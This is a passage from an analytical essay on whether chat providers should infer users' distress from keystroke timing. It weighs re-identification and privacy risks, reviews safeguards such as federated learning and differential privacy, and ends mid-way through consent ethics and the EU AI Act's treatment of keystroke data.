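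The set sentences came from an online typing test, in which people memorised a sentence and typed it as fast as they could. Each person typed 15 sentences, presumably on the same keyboard and in much the same mood. The everyday typing came from people's normal activities over two and a half years, which is closer to how someone uses a chat assistant. The errors were much higher for the everyday typing.

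Identifying one person among many is harder than checking a claimed identity. Acien and colleagues tested their system with 1,000 candidates, using 500 key presses on file for each and 250 new ones from the person to be identified. On computers, the top-ranked candidate was the right person 67% of the time, or 84% when candidates from other countries could be ruled out. On phones, the top-ranked candidate was the right person 26% of the time, but the right person was among the top 50 in 88% of cases. The young people in Maheux and colleagues' study would have produced that much typing in about four typical days with one app, far less time than it would take to measure their mood from typing.

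Typing alone could not identify an unknown person among all ChatGPT's users. At an error rate of 3.3%, comparing a sample with a million accounts would produce about 33,000 false matches. But a provider also knows each account's time zone, language and device, which would rule out most of those matches.

### Why deleting the text doesn't make the record anonymous

Liang and colleagues tested how well the timing of typing alone identifies people. They reduced each day of typing from each of 17 adolescents to a histogram, which counted how many intervals fell into each of 100 ranges. Their models identified the typist from a histogram with 87% to 91% accuracy, compared with 91% to 93% from the words. The models may have partly recognized the phone rather than its owner, but that would still let someone link two records.

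Even if a provider deleted the messages and replaced each user's name with a random number, anyone who had the timings and another sample of typing from a named person could look for a match. González and colleagues suggest linking accounts in this way to catch people who harass others or groom children online. The same method could link someone's work account to one they had opened under another name to ask about self-harm. Getting a second sample might not be difficult, because a web page can record key timings without special browser permission.

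### Age, illness and copied text

Typing data can reveal a person's approximate age even without the text. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability*, published in 2025, studied 177 healthy adults in South Korea who used a phone keyboard that recorded when each key was pressed and released. The keyboard recorded only the type of key, such as a Korean letter, an English letter or delete. From a week of typing, the study's best model estimated the age of people it had not been trained on with an average error of 3.6 years.

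That model used typing data from every app on the phone, and only 52 of the participants were 30 or older. Nobody was under 19, so the study doesn't show whether typing could distinguish a 16-year-old from an adult, which is the distinction ChatGPT's age prediction is meant to make. An average error of 3.6 years would make that hard. The model would still be accurate enough to tell many people in their twenties from people in their fifties, which is useful to an advertiser or an employer.

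Typing can also reveal signs of illness, as Alfalahi and colleagues' pooled results showed for Parkinson's disease, cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease. Inferring these conditions has the same base-rate problem as inferring distress. If 1% of a provider's older users had Parkinson's disease, and a test had the pooled sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 83%, about 5% of the users it flagged would have the disease.

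A doctor could not diagnose anyone on that basis, but an insurer might still want the list because the people on it would be about five times as likely as average to have the disease. A company can profit from a prediction that is wrong about most of the people it flags, while those people pay more or lose an opportunity without learning why.

A typing record can also show whether someone composed a text or copied it. Writers tend to pause before difficult passages, while people copying a text type more steadily. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, a simple model used seven timing features to distinguish genuine writing from copied or faked typing, with an AUC of 0.83 in data from 4,971 writers. A university might want such a check, but a student who agreed to typing analysis for their own wellbeing might not expect their tutor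 to see the result.

### What timing reveals about the words

The time between two key presses depends partly on which keys they are. Typists usually hit two keys faster with different hands than with the same finger, so the intervals give clues about the letters. In *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, Song, Wagner and Tian (2001) studied encrypted connections that sent each key press separately, so an eavesdropper could see when someone typed but not what. Each pair of key presses leaked about one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Combining these clues made searching for a password about 50 times faster.

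The timing of keystrokes also carries some information about what was typed. According to *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, researchers have found that intervals between keys vary with how predictable the next letter is, and that typing data can help a program analyse grammar. These findings would not let an attacker read a message directly from its timings, but an attacker who can guess the likely words could use the timings to choose between them.

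A chat provider would be unusually well placed to guess what a user typed from the timing of their keystrokes, because it already has the user's finished messages. If it also recorded the timings, it would have thousands of examples of how that person types known words. It could use these to try to infer what the person typed and deleted, even if its software never recorded the deleted letters. It is unclear how much of a draft this would recover.

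### Why deleted drafts are especially sensitive

If the software records letters as well as timings, it captures deleted text directly, so no one has to guess it from the timings. The user in the earlier typing example wrote "im sa", deleted the last two letters and sent "im ok." Someone else might write that her husband hits her, delete it and ask how to change a lock. These deleted words could be the most informative part of the record for detecting distress, but the user decided not to share them.

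People often type a message and then decide not to send it. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Das and Kramer studied 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% had typed at least one post or comment that they didn't publish. They recorded that someone had typed something, but not the text itself.

A deleted draft is also easy to misread. People delete jokes, sentences meant for another window, passwords pasted by mistake and angry remarks they no longer mean. A sent message at least shows what the user was willing to say, but a reviewer can't know whether the user deleted a draft because it was too revealing or because it was untrue.

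### How data collected for one purpose serve another

In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about young users in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, Facebook told advertisers in the document that it could detect from teenagers' posts when they felt insecure, stressed or worthless. Facebook called the report misleading. It said it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis of anonymous, aggregated data was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

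The leak suggests that some Facebook staff thought advertisers would value knowing how teenagers felt, but it is not evidence that any teenager saw an advertisement because they felt worthless. Even aggregated data could be useful to advertisers, since an advertiser who knows that teenagers feel worst on a certain evening can advertise then without identifying any of them.

Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, gave data from those conversations to Loris, a company that sold customer service software. Loris had grown out of the charity, which owned part of it. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and the charity ended it within days. The charity said that it had removed personal details before sharing the data and that Loris had not had access to the data since early 2020.

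Many people objected even though the data were supposedly anonymous, because someone who texts a crisis line doesn't expect to help a company sell software. Typing data would be harder to defend as anonymous, because typing rhythm can itself identify the typist and can't be removed the way names can be removed from a conversation.

Two comparisons of chatbot policies show which rules would probably apply to typing data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

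| | Six US developers, mostly as of May 2025 (King and colleagues) | Five chatbots, February 2026 (Christakis) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All six appear to train on chats by default | All five train on chats by default |
| Human review | Google and OpenAI describe people reviewing chats for training | All five reserve the right to have people read chats |
| Retention | All six appear to keep some chat data indefinitely | Up to three years for reviewed chats after a user deletes them, and seven for safety scores, at some providers |

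Choices about training can have effects that users don't expect. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if a user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Christakis found that at least two providers override a user's opt-out for a whole conversation if the user gives a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it.

If a provider treated a distress score as safety data and kept it for seven years, the record that someone had seemed distressed one evening could outlast the messages and typing data it was based on. The user or a later reviewer would then have nothing to check the score against.

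Human review also exposes more than the policies suggest. King and colleagues cite reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person. Of the six developers, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them, and removing these would not hide a person's typing rhythm.

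Advertising gives providers another reason to infer how people feel. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. According to Christakis, personalised advertising is on by default and draws on past chats and stored memories if the user has memory switched on. All five providers promise in some form not to sell user data, but a company can use the data to choose advertisements without selling it.

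Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported in August 2026 that Meta says it may use conversations with its assistant to personalise advertisements, though not those about sensitive topics such as health. A rule based on topics may not cover distress inferred from typing, because someone who types haltingly may be asking about a topic that isn't sensitive, such as a spreadsheet.

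Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health and wellbeing, which would not be used for training or advertising and would have strict limits on retention and little human access. This could protect people who know they are about to discuss something sensitive. It would do less for people who haven't disclosed their distress, since they would have no reason to switch it on for a routine task, such as asking about a spreadsheet.

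### Keeping less data

Engineers can reduce the exposure in several ways, which differ in what leaves the user's device:

| Method | What leaves the device |
|---|---|
| Short retention | The full typing record, which the provider soon deletes |
| Daily summaries | A few numbers or a histogram for each day |
| Federated learning | Changes to a shared model, but no typing |
| Differential privacy | Usually data or model changes with random noise added |
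| On-device processing | Nothing, or only the result |

Short retention need not make tonight's prediction any less accurate. It seems to conflict with a personal baseline, which takes weeks to build, but the provider can update an average without keeping the old data:

new average = old average + (today's value − old average) ÷ number of days

The provider could delete each day's typing at midnight and keep only running averages and a similar measure of their spread. If someone's typing irregularity averaged 220 ms over 29 days and was 280 ms on day 30, the provider could calculate the new average, 222 ms, without the earlier typing data. It could then no longer train new models on old data or investigate a complaint about last month's alarm, and the averages would still describe the person.

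Daily summaries remove more information. A daily histogram of the intervals between key presses doesn't preserve their order, so it reveals almost nothing about particular words or deleted drafts. The effect on accuracy depends on the feature. Shannon entropy can be calculated from the histogram alone, but the device would have to calculate sample entropy before discarding the order of the intervals.

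Summaries do little to hide who someone is. The histograms that identified the 17 adolescents were daily summaries, and the model that estimated age used medians over six-hour periods. Liang and colleagues therefore tried to remove the identifying information inside their mood model by adding noise to the parts that depended most on the person. This is what happened to the model's F1 score for mood, and to the accuracy with which they could identify someone from the model's internal data:

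| Input | Mood, before and after | Identification, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Typing alone | 0.514 to 0.425 | 56% to 26% |
| Words alone | 0.563 to 0.541 | 76% to 52% |
| Words and typing | 0.577 to 0.574 | 64% to 31% |

Hiding the person's identity reduced accuracy much more when the model had only typing data. The same was true in the comparison described earlier, where the loss was even larger. The 26% identification rate is still more than four times what guessing among 17 people would achieve. The method protects the model's internal data, so a provider that kept the original timings could still use them to identify people.

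*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* proposes a simpler method, which is to round every interval down to a multiple of 5 ms. This hardly affects a pause of several seconds but blurs the finer differences between typists. The paper estimates the gain in privacy from a model instead of measuring it. It also cites an experiment in which a much coarser clock, accurate to 15 ms, raised the error in identifying people by 4.2%. Most of the identifying information survived, whether that figure means percentage points or a relative increase. Rounding also has little effect on averages over thousands of key presses.

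### Training a model without collecting the typing

A provider needs examples from many people to train a model, and federated learning lets it train one without gathering those examples in one place. The server sends every device a copy of the model. Each device adjusts its copy using its own data and sends back only the adjusted settings, called weights. The server averages them, giving more influence to devices with more data, and repeats the process:

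new weight = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight from device k, nₖ is the number of examples on that device and n is the total. If training gives a weight of 0.2 on a phone with 300 examples and 0.6 on a phone with 100, the new weight is 0.3.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *FedMood*, tried this with BiAffect typing and phone movement data from 20 people, 12 of whom had bipolar disorder. The model had to say whether each typing session came from someone whose depression score was at least 8 on the Hamilton scale. The researchers divided the data among imaginary hospitals and compared federated learning with ordinary training on all the data together. These are the ranges across three versions of the model, with four hospitals:

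| How the data were divided | Accuracy with pooled data | Accuracy with federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, so every hospital had a similar mix | 80–82% | 81–83% |
| Unevenly, with different patients at each hospital | 82–84% | 72–77% |

Federated learning did not reduce accuracy when the data were evenly mixed, but reduced it by up to about 11 percentage points when they were not. Data on phones are even less evenly mixed, because each phone holds a single person's typing. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the model on sessions from the same 20 people. It may have scored well partly by recognising them, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than either method's accuracy.

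Other studies disagree about whether federated training performs worse than pooled training. In *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) predicted whether students felt positive, neutral or negative from data such as movement and app use. Their federated model had an AUC of 0.744 and did better than pooled training, but part of the model was specific to each country, which could explain the gain. They also cite an earlier study of mood and depression in which federated models performed about 10% to 15% worse than pooled ones.

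Federated learning keeps data with each participant, so the privacy it provides depends on who the participants are. Kalpande and colleagues treated each of six countries as one participant, so a similar arrangement would keep data inside a country but not on a student's phone. *FedMood* treated hospitals the same way. To keep the promise that typing data never leave a user's device, a chat provider would have to train on that device, which would also need the user's mood ratings to learn from.

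Even then, weights adjusted on one person's typing reflect that typing, and someone who compares them with the weights the server sent out may be able to infer something about it. Engineers can encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, or add noise to them.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

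Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain user's data were included:

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance they could justify after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
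| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

A small ε therefore protects people well, but an ε of 5 guarantees very little protection. The values add up across reports, so an app that sent one report a day with an ε of 0.1 would reach a total of 3 after 30 days, which allows a factor of 20.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise proportional to the most one person could change the result, divided by ε. Suppose an app caps backspace rates at 50% and a provider wants the average for 1,000 users. One person can change that average by at most 0.05 percentage points. With an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.07 points, so the provider learns the average almost exactly.

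If each phone instead added noise to its own user's rate before sending it, protecting the user would require noise with a standard deviation of about 71 points. Patients and healthy people differed by 2 points in Liu and colleagues' study, so that much noise would hide any sign of distress.

Differential privacy conflicts with distress alerts in a way that better engineering can't fix. It ensures that a result hardly depends on any one person, but an alert about someone has to depend on that person. A provider could use differential privacy to train a model or publish statistics, but not to hide from itself which users seem distressed while still responding to them.

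Adding noise can also make the trained model worse. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* cites a typing study in which accuracy fell by about 15% each time ε dropped by 0.1. At that rate, lowering ε by 0.5 would cut a model's accuracy by more than half. However, *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) describes a speech-based diagnosis system that kept its performance with differential privacy and other protections. These results are hard to compare without knowing each system's ε and how much data it had.

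### Processing on the device

The strongest protection for the data is to analyse them on the user's own phone or computer and send nothing. Axios describes Apple's assistant features as the most private option it examined, because the device handles requests itself when it can. Christakis notes that chatbot models small enough for a personal device are usually less capable, and that most people lack the hardware or skill to run them. A typing model is much smaller and may need only a few dozen numbers, so a phone could run the same model as a server and get the same score.

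Although the typing would stay on the phone, acting on that score can reveal the most sensitive conclusion drawn from it, that the user seems distressed. The app could show a helpline banner without sending the provider any information. But the assistant's replies usually come from a server, so the app would have to share that conclusion with the server to make the replies gentler or send the conversation to a more careful model. It would have to share it with another person to alert a trusted contact.

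The provider also needs feedback to find out whether its alarms are accurate. If no data leave the device, the provider can't count false alarms or notice that the model works badly for older people. It could ask volunteers to share their results, or collect totals protected by differential privacy, but the totals would also have to include some measure of how people really felt.

Even if the result stays on the device, a parent, partner or colleague may see a banner on a shared tablet, and a controlling partner may be the reason for the distress. A user who is alone would still learn that the app had been judging their state of mind from how they typed, which they might find helpful or intrusive. The alarm could also be just as wrong as one calculated on a server.

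## Consent, autonomy and the case for helping people who do not ask

Processing typing data on the device limits who sees it, but doesn't settle whether a provider should look for hidden distress at all. Some people argue that a provider able to spot it has a duty to look. Others think users should decide whether anyone looks.

### The case for looking

The strongest argument for detection has four premises:

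1. Some people at serious risk tell nobody.
2. Their typing or pattern of use could reveal some of them.
3. A mild response, such as showing a helpline number, could help them and would cost people flagged by mistake very little.
4. A provider that can help at so little cost should do so.

If all four claims are true, a provider should look for distress in users who haven't disclosed it. The argument relies on what philosophers call a duty of easy rescue, such as the duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond when doing so would only get your clothes wet.

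Many people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, estimates that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts had told someone. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 12% to 82%. Disclosure was less common among people who had died by suicide than in community samples. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, a Dutch survey, people who had told nobody were more likely to have few social contacts, so there may be no one around to notice.

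However, people who say nothing to friends or doctors may still tell an assistant. The meta-analysis found that people disclosed more when writing online than when speaking. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), 53 American adults described turning to AI in a mental health crisis. About a third did so because they feared that people would judge them, and about a third had no professional or friend available at the time. The study recruited only people who had sought support from AI, so it can't show how many others hide their distress from an assistant too, and those are the people typing analysis is meant for.

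The premise with the weakest evidence is that typing could reveal people who need help but do not ask for it. No published study has tested this in people using a chat assistant, and serious risk is probably rare enough that most alarms would be false. Better research could change that, but the possibility of a useful signal justifies only studies with volunteers, not flagging users.

The benefit of a mild response is easier to test. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, 2024) describes a trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. The participants had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to contact the helpline, most often because they thought their problems weren't serious enough. The website randomly gave half of them a message tailored to their reason and the others standard advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those with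 the tailored message clicked a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of making contact later, to 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55 for standard advice.

About a third of both groups clicked, which is encouraging because fewer than 10% of the people who take the website's usual self-test go on to its contact page. But more than a third of participants dropped out, and all participants had come to a suicide helpline's website of their own accord. Someone who has asked an assistant about a spreadsheet hasn't taken that step and may ignore the same link.

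A mild response, such as a banner with a helpline number, can annoy people who don't need it, and it also requires the provider to analyse everybody's typing to decide who sees it. The provider could avoid this analysis by showing the number to everyone.

Even if an effective response took little effort or money, a duty to help someone in visible danger is different from a duty to search for people in danger. A passer-by who sees a child drowning has a duty to help, but no duty to put cameras in other people's gardens in case a child falls into a pond. If being able to detect distress created a duty to look for it, phone keyboard makers would have a stronger duty than chat providers, because they could observe typing in every app.

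A defender could answer that an assistant takes on some of a confidant's responsibilities because it invites people to confide in it. That seems right, but a confidant's main responsibility is to listen to what people say, which supports reading users' words carefully more than timing their key presses.

### The case against

People normally decide who learns how they feel, and when. Someone may tell a sister but not an employer, or wait until after an exam to tell anyone. Inferring distress from typing takes that choice away, most completely when the inference is correct. A more accurate model would therefore strengthen this objection, even though it would cause fewer false alarms.

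In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2025), 58 people with psychosis in the UK discussed a proposed system that would use phone and wearable data to predict relapse. One said, "I feel like I'm entitled to make my own analysis", and wanted to tell the psychiatrist about it in person. Several expected to change their behaviour to look well, for example by going out when they would rather stay at home. They were worried about clinicians who had power over their care. A chat provider doesn't have that power, but one that alerted parents or the police could put similar pressure on its users.

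One reply is that distress can itself undermine autonomy. A person in a suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh their options, and may later be glad that someone stepped in. This is a good reason to override a refusal when the danger is clear and immediate, but a poor reason to screen everyone on weak evidence, because most of the people denied a choice would have been able to make it.

Another reply is that an inference reveals little if no person learns of it. An app that calculated a score on the phone, used it to make a reply gentler and then deleted the score would intrude much less than one that emailed a parent. Still, the gentler app would treat a user who wanted a plain answer about a spreadsheet as someone who needed careful handling.

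### The friend or teacher who notices

People infer each other's moods all the time. A teacher doesn't need permission to notice that a pupil has stopped talking to friends, and most people would think less of a teacher who noticed and did nothing.

The theory of contextual integrity helps explain when this comparison works. *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives* (Nicholas, Shilton and colleagues, 2019) explains that people's expectations of privacy depend on the type of information, who receives it, how they use it, and conditions such as confidentiality. A pupil knows that the teacher can see them and expects the teacher to care. Someone typing to an assistant expects it to read the message they send, but probably not to analyse their pauses and deletions, which a friend receiving the same message couldn't see.

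A friend can also ask "Are you all right?", accept the answer and forget about it. The comparison with a friend works best for an assistant that asks, accepts the answer and keeps no record, but it fails for a provider that scores hundreds of millions of strangers, stores the results and may profit from knowing how they feel.

Even attention from people who care can be unwelcome. Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, ran online discussions with 30 people aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Some hesitated to confide in loved ones because those people might start watching for warning signs in ordinary conversation. An assistant that monitored everyone would watch for these signs even in users who had confided in nobody.

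### Why monitoring can make people hide distress

The best evidence that monitoring discourages disclosure comes from Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*. Participants, all of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the previous six months, received three phone surveys a day for 30 days. If someone rated an active suicidal thought at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to contact them within 12 hours. Afterwards, 81 participants recalled having suicidal thoughts while answering a survey, and 48 of them (59%) said they had understated or hidden those thoughts at least once.

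Among those who had considered doing so, 70% to 80% said they didn't want the researchers to contact them. At least half feared a visit from the emergency services, and about a third feared being put in hospital against their will. The fear of a visit evidently persisted even though the researchers had explained that survey answers alone would not lead to one. The researchers never had to arrange such a visit.

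The study had no comparison group without these calls, so some people might have hidden their thoughts anyway. In an earlier study that Knorr and Ammerman cite, only 22% understated their suicidal intent. But the reasons people gave suggest that the prospect of a response explains at least part of the concealment.

The calls also had little measurable benefit. When people's suicidal thoughts had been stronger than usual, their score at the next survey, on a scale from 4 to 20, was only 0.27 points lower after a call than without one. Looking back, though, about 68% of participants believed the calls had reduced their suicidal thinking at least somewhat.

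A milder response would probably discourage fewer people. Of the 43 participants who suggested improvements, 23 said they would feel fully comfortable only without certain measures, such as calls, emergency visits or forced hospital stays. Seven said information about sources of help encouraged them to answer honestly, and three felt more comfortable knowing someone would check on them.

People hide their thoughts from clinicians for similar reasons. According to *When the clinician becomes the manager*, patients fear stigma, overreaction and losing their autonomy in hospital, and find it easier to speak to someone who listens without judging or overreacting. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, found that about a third of the videos presented disclosure as leading to punishment, often a hospital stay. The posts can't show how common that belief is, but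 they may spread it.

Supporters of typing analysis could cite these findings in its favour, since someone who lies on a questionnaire still has to type. But users who know about the analysis can dictate, paste in text from another app or stop using the assistant, so giving notice lets the most frightened users avoid detection. A provider that gives no notice makes consent impossible and prevents this avoidance only until users find out. It might then lose the trust of people who confide in an assistant because they fear human judgement. Nobody has measured how giving or withholding notice would affect what people disclose to an assistant.

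### Samaritans Radar

In 2014, the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter add-on that scanned people's public tweets without their consent. After a user signed up, an algorithm checked the tweets of the accounts they followed for words and phrases that might indicate distress. If it found any, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. At launch, Samaritans described the app as a safety net that would make people less likely to miss a call for help.

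Samaritans Radar analysed the tweets of people who had not agreed to take part and sent alerts about them to followers who had. *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, a petition to Twitter, objected that the app judged people's mental state without their knowledge and passed that judgement to their followers. It said the app was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts the day after its launch. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reported that critics also feared stalkers and bullies would use the alerts to find people at their weakest, and that some said the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable.

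Samaritans replied that subscribers could already see these tweets, and that the app only gave them "a second chance to see a call for help". Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication* notes that the alerts made certain tweets much more visible. A sad remark that would have gone unnoticed among hundreds of others arrived in a follower's inbox, labelled as a possible sign of distress. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported that people could opt out by sending the charity a direct message on Twitter. But they first had to know the app existed.

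Samaritans launched the app on 29 October and suspended it nine days later. The charity apologised for any distress the app had caused and promised to delete the data, according to Civil Society's *Data from controversial Samaritans app to be deleted* (2014). It closed the app permanently in March 2015. The UK's data protection regulator later concluded that the charity had failed to comply with data protection law, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015).

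Nine days was too short to show whether the alerts helped anyone. In one respect, the objections would apply more strongly to typing analysis, because people had chosen to publish their tweets. But a banner that only the user sees would avoid Radar's most obvious danger, alerting someone who wished the user harm.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys show that people's willingness to share data depends heavily on what the data are and who receives them. Nicholas and colleagues asked 211 adults about data from their phones. This table shows the percentage who would like an app that shared each type or wouldn't mind:

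| Type of data | With a doctor | With an electronic health record | With family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| Mood | 82% | 72% | 51% |
| Physical activity | 77% | 72% | 52% |
| Social activity | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| Calls and texts | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Location | 58% | 50% | 46% |

Nicholas and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness to share between people with and without depression or anxiety. But the participants had already joined a study that collected phone data, and the researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder. The general public might be less willing to share.

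People with psychosis seem more divided. In *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, Zhang, Eisner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 309 people in the UK. Of these, 42.7% were comfortable with university researchers using passive data and 23.6% were uncomfortable, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Only 4 of 20 types of information were acceptable to more than half of respondents, including heart rate (55%), sleep (53%) and mood (53%). Among the 58 people Eisner and colleagues interviewed, 43 mentioned privacy concerns, but 25 had few concerns of their own, and one interviewee liked the idea of "being watched over".

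These surveys asked different questions, so they can't show which diagnosis makes people most cautious. *Psychiatry Outpatients’ Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data* likewise found that patients generally accepted such research, though some would not share their data with researchers or their own therapist.

Roque and Felt (2025) surveyed 1,489 American adults for *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*. Of the existing digital records researchers might request, people were least willing to share keystroke data and their Google search history. They were more willing to share data that had an obvious connection to health, and few people would see a connection between their typing and their health.

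People also worry about their data reaching those who have power over them. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, a review of 40 studies, describes students who feared that university staff they knew would see their data, and employees who feared that their boss would. None of these surveys appears to have included a question about sharing typing data with a chat provider that would use it to look for distress.

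### What valid consent requires

To give valid consent, users have to understand that the provider will draw conclusions about their mental health from how they type. A vague reference to how they "interact" with a service is not enough. In Liu and colleagues' study of backspace rates, participants completed a separate consent form before they switched on the research keyboard. The researchers report that the form explained the purpose of the typing data and how much the keyboard would record.

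A clear explanation can also make people more willing to agree. In *Subjective Perceptions of Digital Phenotyping Measures of Negative Symptoms*, people at high risk of psychosis and their relatives were on average only slightly concerned about digital phenotyping. Speech detection worried them most, mainly because they thought it would record their conversations. Most of that worry went away once interviewers explained that it only detected whether someone was speaking.

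Users also need a real option to refuse, so the assistant has to work just as well without the analysis. They should be able to change their minds later. Mastoras and colleagues, in *Touchscreen typing pattern analysis for remote detection of the depressive tendency*, let participants withdraw at any time by uninstalling the app or choosing an option in it. Several of the people Eisner and colleagues interviewed wanted to choose which data to share, and one wanted a button that would pause everything. About 70% of Roque and Felt's respondents expected to be able to delete all the data they had given to a study.

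Consent to one use of typing data doesn't cover another. If a provider collected key timings to detect bots and later wanted to estimate distress from them, it would have to ask again. Roque and Felt found that most people were comfortable with researchers using data for the original purpose, but not for purposes still unknown. When Eisner and colleagues asked how often people would want to renew their consent, the most common answer was monthly. But users might start dismissing monthly requests without reading them, so asking whenever the use changes matters more.

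Four common arrangements meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Who agrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The user, when opening an account | Few people read them, and refusing means not using the assistant |
| Opt-in while well | The user, at a calm moment | People who hide their distress may never opt in |
| Parental consent | A parent | The teenager may object, or the parent may be the cause of the distress |
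| Research waiver | An ethics committee | The people whose data researchers use have no say |

People come closest to giving valid consent when they opt in while they are well, which is how OpenAI's Trusted Contact already works. A provider could reach more of the people who tell nobody about their distress by offering the choice to every new user instead of hiding it in a menu.

The timing of a consent request also matters. Short and colleagues asked people to join their typing study during a visit to the emergency department after a trauma. An ethics board approved this and all the participants agreed, but someone who has just been in a car crash may find it hard to think carefully about what an app will record.

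A provider could ask for both a parent's consent and the teenager's own. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* describes a study that required both. Maheux and colleagues' study of young people's chatbot use relied on parental consent and a research waiver. Ethics committees usually reserve waivers for low-risk research that would otherwise be impractical. That reasoning doesn't apply to an alert, which has direct consequences for one person.

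### Consent given before a crisis

Someone who opts in while well may change their mind in a crisis. Suppose a user agrees in May that the assistant may contact her brother if she seems suicidal. In November it is about to do so, and she tells it not to. She was calmer in May, and she may have agreed because she knows how she thinks when she is ill. Philosophers call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. But she may have a good reason to refuse now, for example if her brother has become violent.

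Psychiatric patients sometimes write crisis plans in advance. *The effects of crisis plans for patients with psychotic and bipolar disorders* describes a Dutch trial designed to compare how often patients need emergency care or go into hospital, including against their will. One group writes a plan with a patient's advocate, another writes one with only their clinician, and a third has no plan. Patients who work through a plan with someone else can discuss what should happen if they later refuse help, which a user who ticks a box in an app probably won't have thought about.

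Illness can also make people more or less willing to share data. One person Eisner and colleagues interviewed said they would probably agree to share data when really unwell, while others thought location tracking could make them paranoid. What people choose while well may therefore be a poor guide to what they would want in a crisis.

The earlier agreement should override a refusal only if there is good evidence that the person can't currently make the decision. A doctor can look for that evidence by talking to the person. A provider that relied on how a user types would be using its inference of distress to dismiss her when she says she is fine, and that inference is what she disputes. If she had written that she was about to harm herself, the provider would have separate evidence, and her earlier consent would be a strong reason to contact her brother. If the provider had only the way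 she types as evidence, it should accept her refusal but could still offer her a helpline number.

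## What the law says about inferring distress

A user's agreement or refusal also has legal effects, which vary between countries and with small details of how a feature works. Suppose a chat assistant records the timing of key presses, flags users whose typing suggests distress and shows them a helpline banner. No court appears to have ruled on such a feature, so applying the law means reasoning from definitions, official guidance and rulings about other products.

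### How the EU's AI Act treats typing and words

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition systems. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, describes these as AI systems "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Biometric data are personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

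Official guidance treats typing rhythm as biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, lists inferring emotions from keystrokes as an example of using biometric data, but not inferring them from the content of a text. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeats both examples and groups stylometry, the analysis of writing style, with text content. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

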